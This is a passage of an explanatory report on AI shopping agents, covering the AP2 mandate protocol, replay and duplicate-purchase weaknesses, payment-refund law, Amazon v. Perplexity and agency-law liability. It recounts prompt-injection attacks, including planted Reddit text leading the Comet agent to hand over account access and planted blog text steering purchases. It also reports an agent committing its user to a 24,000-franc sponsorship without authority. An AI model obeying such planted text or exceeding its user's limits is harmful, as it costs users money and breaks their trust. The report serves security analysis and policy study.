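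The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. If a credential provider's software treated the maximum as dollars, her agent could spend $40,000 instead of $400.

The mandates also cover only the sale to her. Version 0.2 leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another and the agency's own order with the airline. If the agency signs an order for a $385 economy seat and the airline issues something else, she can hold the agency to its signed order, and the agency has to resolve the discrepancy with the airline.

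### A valid mandate for the wrong purchase

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treat every agent as a potential attacker. The limits are meant to cap the loss when an agent chooses badly.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined what an attacker could still do under version 0.2. They listed 48 threats and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one of five ways of arranging the agents and their tools. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. An attacker can often succeed without forging anything, by changing what the agent reads before the user signs, such as a product listing or search result. The signature then protects an order the user never wanted. In one arrangement, the user's agent and the shop's agent rely on the same tool server,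 so whoever controls that server can influence both sides of the sale.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of prompt injection in the first version, also found that the signatures don't make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. Any such scheme probably has this limit, since a trusted surface can't show the user that a planted sentence steered her agent away from a cheaper seat.

### Using the same mandate twice

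In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness in the first version. The specification didn't require anyone to check whether a mandate had already been used. An agent that gets no reply tends to try again, and several copies of an agent may work at once, so a shop that checked only the signature and expiry time could charge the user twice. An attacker who found a mandate in a debugging log could also submit it again, or redirect it to another shop.

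Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, propose a gatekeeper program between the agents and the payment system. It first computes

*H* = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ shop ‖ scope),

where ‖ means joining the pieces of text together, and compares the result with a hash inside the signed mandate. A mandate meant for one shop therefore fails at another. The gatekeeper then looks up the mandate's nonce, a value that it accepts only once. It checks and records the nonce in a single step, so two copies that arrive at the same moment can't both pass. It can forget each nonce after 60 seconds, because by then it would reject the mandate as too old.

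They tested the two checks separately and together:

| What the gatekeeper checks | The same mandate again at the same shop | A mandate redirected elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| Also that the mandate is unused | Blocked | Accepted |
| Also the task, agent, shop and scope | Accepted | Blocked |
| All of these | Blocked | Blocked |

With both checks, the gatekeeper stopped every attack and raised no false alarms, while the ordinary checks stopped none of the attacks. At 10,000 transactions a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds, most of it on the signature. The list of used nonces needed about 12 megabytes at most.

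These were simulations with a mock shop, and the 0% and 100% figures follow almost automatically from the design, since the ordinary checks had no way to detect a repeat. The low overhead is the more useful result, because it leaves payment companies little excuse for accepting a mandate twice. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the gatekeeper offers no protection if someone manipulates an agent into obtaining a new mandate for the wrong thing.

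Version 0.2 added defences against replay, including the hash that ties each closed mandate to one order. But an open mandate can still produce several closed ones. Suppose the woman's open mandate allows two agencies, and her agent signs a $385 order at one and a $390 order at the other at the same time. Each order is below $400 and each closed mandate is new, so a list of used mandates wouldn't reveal the duplicate purchase, and she ends up with two tickets.

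AP2 forbids this, but makes the shopping agent's own software responsible for following the rule. The software must wait for a signed rejection of the first order before it signs another. Credential providers, networks and processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates. It seems odd to rely on the agent's side when the same document treats agents as attackers. The credential provider is better placed to enforce the rule, since it receives both requests to use her card.

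In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe how a payment system could set aside the money before approving a payment, much as agents can reserve a purchase in a shared record, and then issue a credential that works once. They are executives of ChainIT, which has a payment product built around this idea, but the idea is sound. Aviv and colleagues still include replay among the threats to version 0.2. They score it 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 where several agents can use a mandate at once, both below their threshold of 7 for high risk.

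### What the card networks check

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, mainly helps a shop recognise the agent. The agent signs its web requests with a key that the shop can look up, and indicates whether it is browsing or paying. It can also pass on details that help the shop recognise the customer. An airline could use the protocol to tell an approved shopping agent from an unwanted bot, but the agent's signature alone wouldn't prove that its user had set a $400 limit.

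Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, it links the customer's identity and instructions to the outcome in one tamper-resistant record that all parties can consult in a dispute. Mastercard developed it with Google, and the FIDO Alliance describes it as compatible with AP2.

EMVCo published a draft framework for standing instructions on 1 September 2026. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. Three purchases may fit the budget and a fourth exceed it, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. AP2 also has a budget limit, but somebody has to keep the running total. EMVCo proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where payment companies can register, look up and update what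 the customer has authorised. This could also catch the two airline tickets. But it would create a shared record of what people have told their agents to buy, which is more than any one shop or bank normally needs to see.

| Scheme | What it mainly verifies | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | That an order and its payment match what the user approved | Version 0.2 is public, with sample code that uses mock payment companies |
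| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent is visiting the shop | Published |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | That the outcome matches the user's instructions | Published |
| EMVCo's framework | What remains of an authorisation over several purchases | A draft, with comments due by 30 September |

These schemes may partly merge. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop specifications for agents' purchases, drawing on AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group doing this work. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the two contributions as a foundation that the alliance still has to evaluate. McConvey (2026) reports that Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are also trying to make their protocols work together.

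People are already shopping through agents. Birch writes that Visa announced live agent transactions in July. Meta reported that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging more than $200, and that 10 million people in the US had downloaded the app in 40 days. None of these figures measures how many purchases came with a signed mandate. As of August, Aviv and colleagues knew of no complete public deployment of AP2, so most people will have to wait a while for the protection it offers.

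### When the bank has to refund her

Payment law predates these schemes and applies with or without a mandate. It distinguishes payments the customer authorised from those she didn't, which is simple when a thief has used her card but harder when her own agent has spent too much.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which a new regulation is due to replace, treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank. She must report an unauthorised payment promptly, and within 13 months at the latest, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, and all of it if she was fraudulent or grossly negligent.

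In the US, the rules depend on how she paid. For a credit card, the Truth in Lending Act limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and she received no benefit from it, so flying on the business-class ticket would weaken her claim. For debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E makes a customer who gives someone else her card or login responsible for that person's payments, even those that exceed what she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting them.

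It isn't clear whether software counts as someone other than the customer under these rules, and neither answer helps her much. A court might regard the agent as her tool, in which case she made the payment herself.

An older credit card case suggests how the argument could go. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that this was not unauthorised use, because the cardholder had voluntarily let the associate use the card, so the $50 cap on liability for unauthorised use didn't protect him. American Express had no way to enforce a private instruction, much as a bank can't enforce a $400 limit that appears only in a chat. With a mandate, the bank or the wallet could see the limit.

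For the flight, the likely results are roughly these:

| What happened | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A thief's agent used her card | Unauthorised, so her bank refunds her |
| The agency charged $2,150 although her mandate said $400 | She has a strong case that she never consented to this payment |
| Her agent dropped the $400 limit, and she approved a mandate without a maximum | Probably authorised, though EU law may offer another route to a refund |
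| Her agent bought a $390 ticket to the wrong city, within the mandate | Authorised, so she depends on the ticket's terms or a claim against the agent's provider |

The other route in the EU covers payments that go through the seller, as card payments do. A customer can claim a refund within eight weeks if she hadn't agreed to an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. The rule suits cases such as a car hire company adding charges later. It also seems to fit a mandate without a maximum fairly well, since someone who usually buys $400 tickets wouldn't expect to pay $2,150. The bank could reply that the customer's agent agreed to the exact amount on her behalf when it signed the closed mandate, and it is hard to predict whether the bank would win.

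In the US, a credit card customer can also dispute a billing error, which includes goods or services that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. She has to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The agency's signed order would help her considerably if it specified a refundable economy seat.

A mandate can therefore make a dispute harder or easier for her, depending on what it contains. If she approved the exact $2,150 order with her fingerprint, she will struggle to convince anyone that she didn't authorise it. If the charge exceeds a limit in the mandate, her signed limit is much better evidence than her memory of a chat. A vague mandate is worst for her, because the bank can use it to show that she authorised something, but it doesn't record what she had in mind.

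Under EU law, a bank can't treat a valid mandate as conclusive, because its record that someone used a payment method isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. Her flatmate may have unlocked her phone, the screen may have left out the cancellation terms, or her agent's provider may have signed the mandate instead of her. An ordinary customer would find it hard to prove any of this, so the outcome depends largely on how seriously the bank takes its duty to show that she consented.

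Once the bank has refunded her, it may try to recover the money from the agency under the card network's rules. AP2 supplies evidence for such disputes, but the networks decide who bears the loss. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the mandates. A customer in the EU may have 13 months to report a payment. If the agency and her agent's provider have both deleted the Checkout Mandate by the time she does, her bank will have a valid Payment Mandate for $385 but no record of whether the ticket was supposed to be refundable.

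## May a website refuse an agent that its user has authorised?

The booking agency may not want to deal with the woman's agent even when a mandate shows that she authorised a $385 ticket. She can let her agent use her money, account and data, but the servers belong to the agency, which may have told the agent's provider to stay away. In the US, much of the argument over whether her permission is enough has arisen under anti-hacking laws, and the leading case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*.

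### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed in support of Perplexity, explains that Comet has three parts. The browser and the Assistant run on the user's computer, while the AI models run on Perplexity's servers. If a user asks for a 12-pack of cat food, this happens:

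1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. If she is logged in, the browser also sends a cookie, a string of characters by which Amazon recognises her.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with her request.
3. A model there works out the next step, such as clicking "Add to basket", and sends the instruction back to her computer.
4. The Assistant clicks the button, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

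The user's password stays on her own computer, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Everything Amazon receives comes from her computer and her account, so the Assistant is impersonating her.

Browsers also send websites a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser, and Comet sent Chrome's. Amazon said in its complaint that Comet was covertly posing as a human customer. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post by a former Mozilla engineer, replies that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave often send Chrome's string too, because many websites work badly with browsers they don't recognise. This explains why Comet would send Chrome's string, but not why Perplexity gave no signal when the Assistant was active, although Amazon had asked for one.

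### From the complaint to the injunction

According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Perplexity's Comet agent out of customers' accounts. Amazon alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round it. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of evading identification and putting customers' data at risk. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. Perplexity answered that Amazon was more interested in showing people ads (Insurance Journal, 2025).

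Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a trial. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the central question was whether the user's consent was enough. The judge found that Comet's access lacked Amazon's authorisation, regardless of what its users had permitted.

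The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, paused it on 17 March.

### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

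On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the injunction. To win under this part of the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses. The judges didn't decide whose authorisation counted, because they concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) and SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) set out the reasoning, which went roughly like this:

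1. Accessing a computer means entering it, as the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).
2. Perplexity's servers didn't enter Amazon's. Only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon, while Perplexity received screenshots from her computer and sent instructions back to it.
3. The Assistant can't be the one that accessed Amazon, because the law punishes "whoever" does so. That word covers people and companies, and the Assistant is a tool.
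4. The user therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The judges supported this with the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and Amazon's reading might have made ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. The Californian law defines access more broadly, but it too applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, so that claim failed for the same reason. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, partly because customers who got a poor result would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use.

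The most debatable step is from "Perplexity's servers didn't connect to Amazon" to "the user did it". Perplexity's models choose the clicks, and Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork replies that this dependence is incidental, since Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the user's computer, and Amazon would hardly be happier. The post also points out that a company could send commands through a user's browser that had nothing to do with her request. The traffic would still come from her computer, although she wouldn't be directing it. A court can easily establish the route the data takes, but that route doesn't always show who is in control.

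### Why Facebook won and Amazon didn't

In 2016 the same appeals court had ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a company whose customers had given it access to their Facebook accounts. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform can revoke a company's access even if users willingly shared their login details, and that a company that continues after a cease-and-desist letter is acting without authorisation. Amazon's case looks very similar, because its customers had agreed to the access, Amazon had objected in writing, and Perplexity had continued anyway.

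The judges distinguished the cases by how the data travelled. Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains. The 2016 opinion had also dealt mainly with authorisation. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, it had assumed without much analysis that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's servers.

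The 2016 rule therefore survives. For an agent, the position under the CFAA in these western states looks roughly like this:

| What happens | Is the user's permission enough to protect the agent's provider? |
|---|---|
| The agent reads pages that anyone can see | It isn't needed, since the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting public data isn't unauthorised access |
| The agent works inside the user's own browser, in her account | Probably, because the user is the one who accesses the site |
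| The provider's servers log in to her account after the site has told it to stop | Probably not, under *Power Ventures* |
| The agent acts with much less direction from her | Undecided |

Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, observes that the decision could give developers a strong incentive to build agents that work through users' browsers and devices. Websites find these agents the hardest to distinguish from their users. A provider that runs its agent on its own servers, under its own name, is easier to hold to account but has less protection from liability under the CFAA.

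### What remains open

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Their decision covers only the two hacking laws and this particular product, and they were assessing Amazon's chances of winning before any trial. Cooley notes that the result could differ if a provider controlled its agent more closely or if the provider's servers communicated directly with the website's.

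Amazon could also rely on contract, since the judges said in a footnote that it can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms primarily bind customers, so Amazon might close the account of a customer who uses Comet, or even sue them, though suing customers one by one is an unattractive way to stop a browser. To reach Perplexity, Amazon would need to show that the company accepted the terms itself or wrongly interfered with customers' contracts with Amazon. LinkedIn succeeded with a contract claim against hiQ after losing to it over the CFAA. A lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

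Amazon could also claim trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with property such as a server. In California the claim requires some damage to the computer or its functioning, as the state's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), so a few agents that put little load on Amazon's servers probably wouldn't qualify. In comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a case in 2007 against a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers, and he wonders whether Amazon might likewise win on another legal theory.

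On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon uses the complaint to accuse Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Since the decision depended on what those servers did, a factual error about them could reopen the question of access.

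A website doesn't need a court order to refuse an agent. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent's shopping service. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says it stores these details securely and that Muse can use them without seeing them. The August decision may stop Amazon from using hacking law against a browser's maker, but it doesn't require Amazon to serve every browser.

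### Signing a request

A user-agent string is a poor basis for admitting or refusing anyone, since any program can send any text. Web Bot Auth, a method that engineers have been developing at the IETF, replaces it with a digital signature. A signed request to an airline might look like this, in simplified form:

```
GET /flights?to=lisbon
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.example"
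Signature-Input: ("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796482800; expires=1796482860;
    keyid="k7Qw..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: mX3f...
```

The agent's provider publishes its public keys at its own web address, here agents.example. The airline fetches the key that matches "keyid" and checks the signature, which covers the airline's address ("@authority"), the provider's address and the times. A copied signature therefore wouldn't work at another website or after a minute. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests this way, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the same idea.

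The signature identifies the provider but not the customer or her limits, so the $2,150 order would carry the same valid signature as a $385 one. To check her permission, the airline still needs either an access token that names her or a signed mandate. A mandate can prove that she authorised a purchase even if the airline does not know the agent presenting the mandate.

Signing is harder for an agent that runs in the user's browser. If Perplexity put the same secret key in every copy of Comet, somebody would soon extract it and use it to sign their own requests. Perplexity could instead give each copy its own key, or have its servers sign each request before the browser sends it. Having its servers sign each request would involve them in every visit to Amazon, and a court might then be less willing to say that only the user was accessing the site.

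### Why a site might refuse

Security is the most serious reason to refuse an agent. Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated an attack in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page. Text planted on the page led the agent to give an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and email. A hijacked agent could also order goods for the attacker from a logged-in Amazon account, and Amazon would have to deal with the refund, whoever is finally liable. Educated Guesswork doubts that this alone explains the lawsuit, because ordinary browsers also have serious flaws and stealing card numbers is easier. Some of the planted text would also be in Amazon's product listings, which Amazon can screen.

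Agents can also burden a site. A person might compare five flights, whereas an agent could compare five hundred and check them again every ten minutes. Agents make fraud harder to detect too, because a shop that spots thieves partly by how they type and click gets little information from this when a thief and an honest customer use the same agent.

These are good reasons to want agents to identify themselves, to limit how fast they work and to exclude those that prove unsafe, but weaker reasons to refuse all agents. Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a company that lists a shop's products under its own brand and takes a share of each sale, but it fits less well when a customer uses software to operate her own account.

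### Why a user might insist

Educated Guesswork argues that a browser should serve the person using it, even where the site would prefer otherwise. People already block ads, translate pages, enlarge text and use screen readers without asking each site for permission. If a site could dictate which software its visitors use, it could ban ad blockers on the same grounds as agents. For somebody who can't use a mouse or struggles with a cluttered page, an agent may be the only practical way to shop alone, and a ban on agents would exclude that customer.

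Amazon has a commercial motive as well as a security one for keeping rivals' agents out of its shop. It sells prominent places in its search results, which an agent can ignore, and it has shopping assistants of its own. One of them, Buy For Me, goes to other shops to buy other brands' products for customers using Amazon's app. EFF argued that a power to police such tools would undermine competition. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued that it could also threaten journalists and researchers who study platforms through accounts that users volunteer.

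The user's case is strongest when her agent identifies itself openly. Perplexity weakened its position by declining to signal when the Assistant was active, but openness might not have helped. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", a program that gives its real name when it fetches web pages for someone using ChatGPT. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too. Such blocking gives the makers of agents another reason to hide them.

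A compromise would be more reasonable. The agent would identify itself and show that its user had authorised it, and the site would admit it unless there was a specific reason not to, such as a recent security failure. A site that still refused would find it harder to present a commercial decision as a security measure.

### Who decides which agents count as verified

If agents sign their requests, somebody still has to decide which signatures to accept. A small shop won't investigate hundreds of agent companies, so it will probably rely on a list from a card network or a company such as Cloudflare, which already maintains one of verified bots. Whoever keeps the list could favour large providers, charge for admission or leave out a competitor. Most websites might then refuse an agent written by a student, even if it was safe. Educated Guesswork describes a related risk with attestation, which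 websites could use to keep out any browser they hadn't approved.

Defenders of signed requests can answer that the method needs no central registry. Anyone with a web address can publish a key, and a site can keep its own list or use several. Sites already block visitors by internet address and suspicious behaviour, often without explanation, and a small provider with a key can at least build a reputation that impostors can't use. This is a fair defence of the technology, but it doesn't help unlisted agents much if most sites use the same list and refuse everyone else. Sites could reduce this danger by letting unknown agents in at a slow pace, with tighter limits on what they may buy, and list-keepers could publish their criteria and hear appeals.

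A site could also give less weight to the agent's maker and more to the user's authorisation. If the woman's bank has verified her and her mandate covers a $385 ticket, the airline has less need to know whether a famous company wrote her agent. It would still need to know whether the agent is likely to overload its servers or leak other people's data, which her mandate can't show.

European law already addresses a similar conflict in banking. The second Payment Services Directive requires banks to let licensed outside companies read a customer's account or start a payment if the customer consents. These companies must identify themselves to the bank, which can shut one out only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access. National regulators grant the licences, so a bank can't exclude a competitor merely by declining to verify it. But a student with a homemade agent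 doesn't have the time or money to get a licence. A duty to admit agents would also be easier to justify for Amazon than for a bookshop with two employees, whose customers can easily buy the same book elsewhere.

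## Who answers when an authorised agent causes harm?

Suppose the booking agency admits the woman's agent, and she still ends up with a $2,150 ticket that she can't cancel. Her bank may refund her, but then the bank or the agency loses the money, and other harms don't involve a payment. To decide who should bear such losses, lawyers often start with the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others.

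### How one person binds another

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal. Suppose a traveller, the principal, tells her human assistant, the agent, to buy a ticket for up to $400. He has actual authority to do so. His actual authority includes implied authority to do whatever the task reasonably requires, such as giving the airline her date of birth. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which describes the Australian rules, adds that courts may infer authority from custom or from an agent's position.

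Apparent authority protects the people the assistant deals with. Suppose he has booked her flights through the same travel agency for years, using her account, and one day he ignores her private limit and buys the $2,150 ticket. She will probably have to pay, because she let the agency believe he was allowed to buy such tickets. South and colleagues explain that this rule spares sellers from investigating every representative before doing business. But the agency's belief has to be reasonable and come from something she did, so a stranger who merely claims to work for her can't bind her.

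A principal can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. If she finds out what the assistant bought and flies on the ticket anyway, the law treats the purchase much as if she had authorised it from the start.

When a human assistant exceeds his authority, he can be sued too. The traveller can claim her loss from him, and if the purchase doesn't bind her, the agency can usually claim its loss from him.

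### Why the rules fit software only by analogy

Nobody can sue a program, because it isn't a legal person. It also doesn't meet the usual legal definition of an agent. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, both sides must agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software doesn't agree to this.

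*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal to amend agency law to recognise programs as agents. That might settle some arguments about contracts, but the program would still have no money to compensate a victim. The paper also objects that most of this literature relies on the common law of countries such as the US and England, and leaves out civil law, religious law and customary law.

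In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law mainly to work out what can go wrong. A human agent has to interpret instructions reasonably, sometimes ask what the principal meant, and tell her facts she would want to know. These requirements seem sensible for an AI agent too, although researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows". A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach her. He then answers to her for what the subagent does. An AI agent that passes a booking to two other agents can't take on that responsibility, so a company has to.

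The analogy is weakest on enforcement. Fines, prison and a bad reputation deter people because people care about money, freedom and what others think of them. Kolt notes that AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, and warns against building agents that do. An agent with its own money to protect could have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

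Agency law could also reward the wrong behaviour if applied carelessly. A principal's liability for a human agent's wrongs often depends on how much control she has over him. Kolt quotes a warning that companies running AI programs could then escape liability by failing to control them.

### Rules that already cover automated acts

Contract law avoids some of these problems by treating the program as a tool. The main US example is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Massachusetts's version (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The woman therefore can't escape the $2,150 contract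 merely because no one read it.

UETA's drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules, such as a car maker's computer ordering parts. They foresaw that software might one day act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the law. The statute leaves most other law in place, so she can still argue that somebody defrauded her or that the agency knew her agent had no authority.

Two of UETA's rules on errors could matter here. Under the first, she may be able to avoid the consequences of an error if she and the agency had agreed on a security procedure and the agency skipped a check that would have caught it. A signed $400 limit that the agency had promised to check could well count as such a procedure. The second rule helps an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 11 tickets instead of 1, and gets no chance to correct it.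 It fits poorly when her own agent made the mistake.

The UN's commission on trade law, UNCITRAL, has written rules that deal more directly with surprising behaviour. Under the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, published by UNCITRAL (2025), an automated system's action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user can't disown an action only because its outcome was unexpected. But an optional article prevents the other party from relying on an action if

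1. the user couldn't reasonably have expected it, and
2. the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

If the agency receives the woman's signed limit of $400 with an order for $2,150, it should know that something is wrong. If the limit appears only in her chat with her agent, the agency probably has no reason to suspect anything, since plenty of people buy business-class tickets.

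A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The UN adopted this one in 2024, but UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of enactments, dated 1 September, doesn't have a column for it yet. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this law and several other UNCITRAL laws.

The best-known decision about a company's own AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning seems sound. If the booking agency's agent described the business-class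 ticket as refundable, the agency should have to honour that. The case gives less guidance on the woman's own agent, because a company runs it but she uses it.

California has gone further by statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*). Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or that somebody else was at fault, so the law removes one defence but doesn't specify how a user and a provider should divide the damages.

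### Four versions of the flight

The woman could lose money on her flight in at least four ways. In each, the outcome depends partly on the country and on contracts that she probably hasn't read, so these are only likely results:

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | Which record would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| She chose "no price limit", and the agent paid $2,150 | She does, unless the screen misled her | Her grant, and a copy of the screen on which she approved it |
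| She set a limit of $400, and the agent paid $2,150 | The agency, if it received the limit. Otherwise she does, perhaps with a claim against her agent's provider | The limit as it reached the agency |
| Planted text led the agent to a $390 ticket that she can't cancel | Whoever planted the text, if anyone can find them. Otherwise probably she does, unless the provider's safeguards were poor | What the agent read before it bought the ticket, and where that came from |
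| The agent chose its provider's partner at $395 over the same kind of seat for $310 | She does, unless the provider misled her or owed her loyalty | The offers that the agent compared, and the provider's deal with the partner |

**A careless grant.** She gave the agent actual authority when she removed the price limit, and the agency had no reason to doubt it. Her best argument would be that she never made a real choice, if the provider had selected "no price limit" in advance and put the alternative behind a menu. The provider should keep the wording and layout she saw, because a record containing only "approved" wouldn't help either side with this argument.

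Yao recounts a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about a man who asked an agent to arrange a talk, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a general request for meetings shouldn't authorise a five-figure payment. If the agent could negotiate without a spending cap or having to ask for confirmation, the companies that built or supplied it may be liable.

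The man in Davos apparently had no written limit to show the organisers, whereas the woman might have one. South and colleagues expect verified delegation to reduce the need for apparent authority, since a seller can check what the user permitted instead of relying on appearances. Verified delegation might also make apparent authority harder to establish, because a court may decide that it isn't reasonable for an agency to ignore a signed limit it can check in a few milliseconds. Flying to Lisbon on the business-class ticket while she disputes it would look a lot like ratification, so she shouldn't use it until the dispute is settled.

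If the agency never received the limit, she would have to claim the extra $1,750 from her agent's provider. That may be difficult in the US, where courts usually don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. She would then have to rely on the contract the provider wrote or on consumer protection law.

Suppose someone who earns commission on ticket sales hides an instruction in a travel blog, and the agent follows it and buys a non-refundable economy seat for $390. The user's signed grant covers any economy seat below $400, and she asked for a refundable one only in the chat. The sale is probably binding if the agency that sold the ticket neither planted the instruction nor knew about it.

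It is less clear whether she can claim from the provider. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers a related situation in which a user's malicious prompt makes an AI tool cause harm. The prompt may count as a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. But the developer may still be partly liable for negligently building a tool that was so easy to exploit. The same reasoning could apply to text planted by a stranger. Prompt injection is now so well known that a provider can hardly call it unforeseeable, but she would still have to show that reasonable safeguards would have stopped this attack. An ordinary record of the purchase wouldn't help her, because it would show a valid order within her limits. She would need a copy of the blog page as the agent read it, and the page may have changed since.

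**A favoured partner.** A human agent who secretly took a commission from the airline would be liable for breaching the duty of loyalty. According to Kolt, that duty forbids profiting from the principal's transactions, helping the other side, competing with the principal, and using her property or confidential information for anyone else's benefit. It isn't clear that a provider owes its users any of these duties, and even if it did, a user would be unlikely to sue over $85.

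Shapira and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue for an alternative, unjust enrichment, under which courts could make AI companies give up profits earned unjustly at other people's expense. A claim on behalf of a million customers who had each lost $85 would be worth bringing, but it would need evidence of the cheaper offers. A record of authorisation may not contain those offers, because the agent never accepted them.

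### Does a signature shift the blame to the user?

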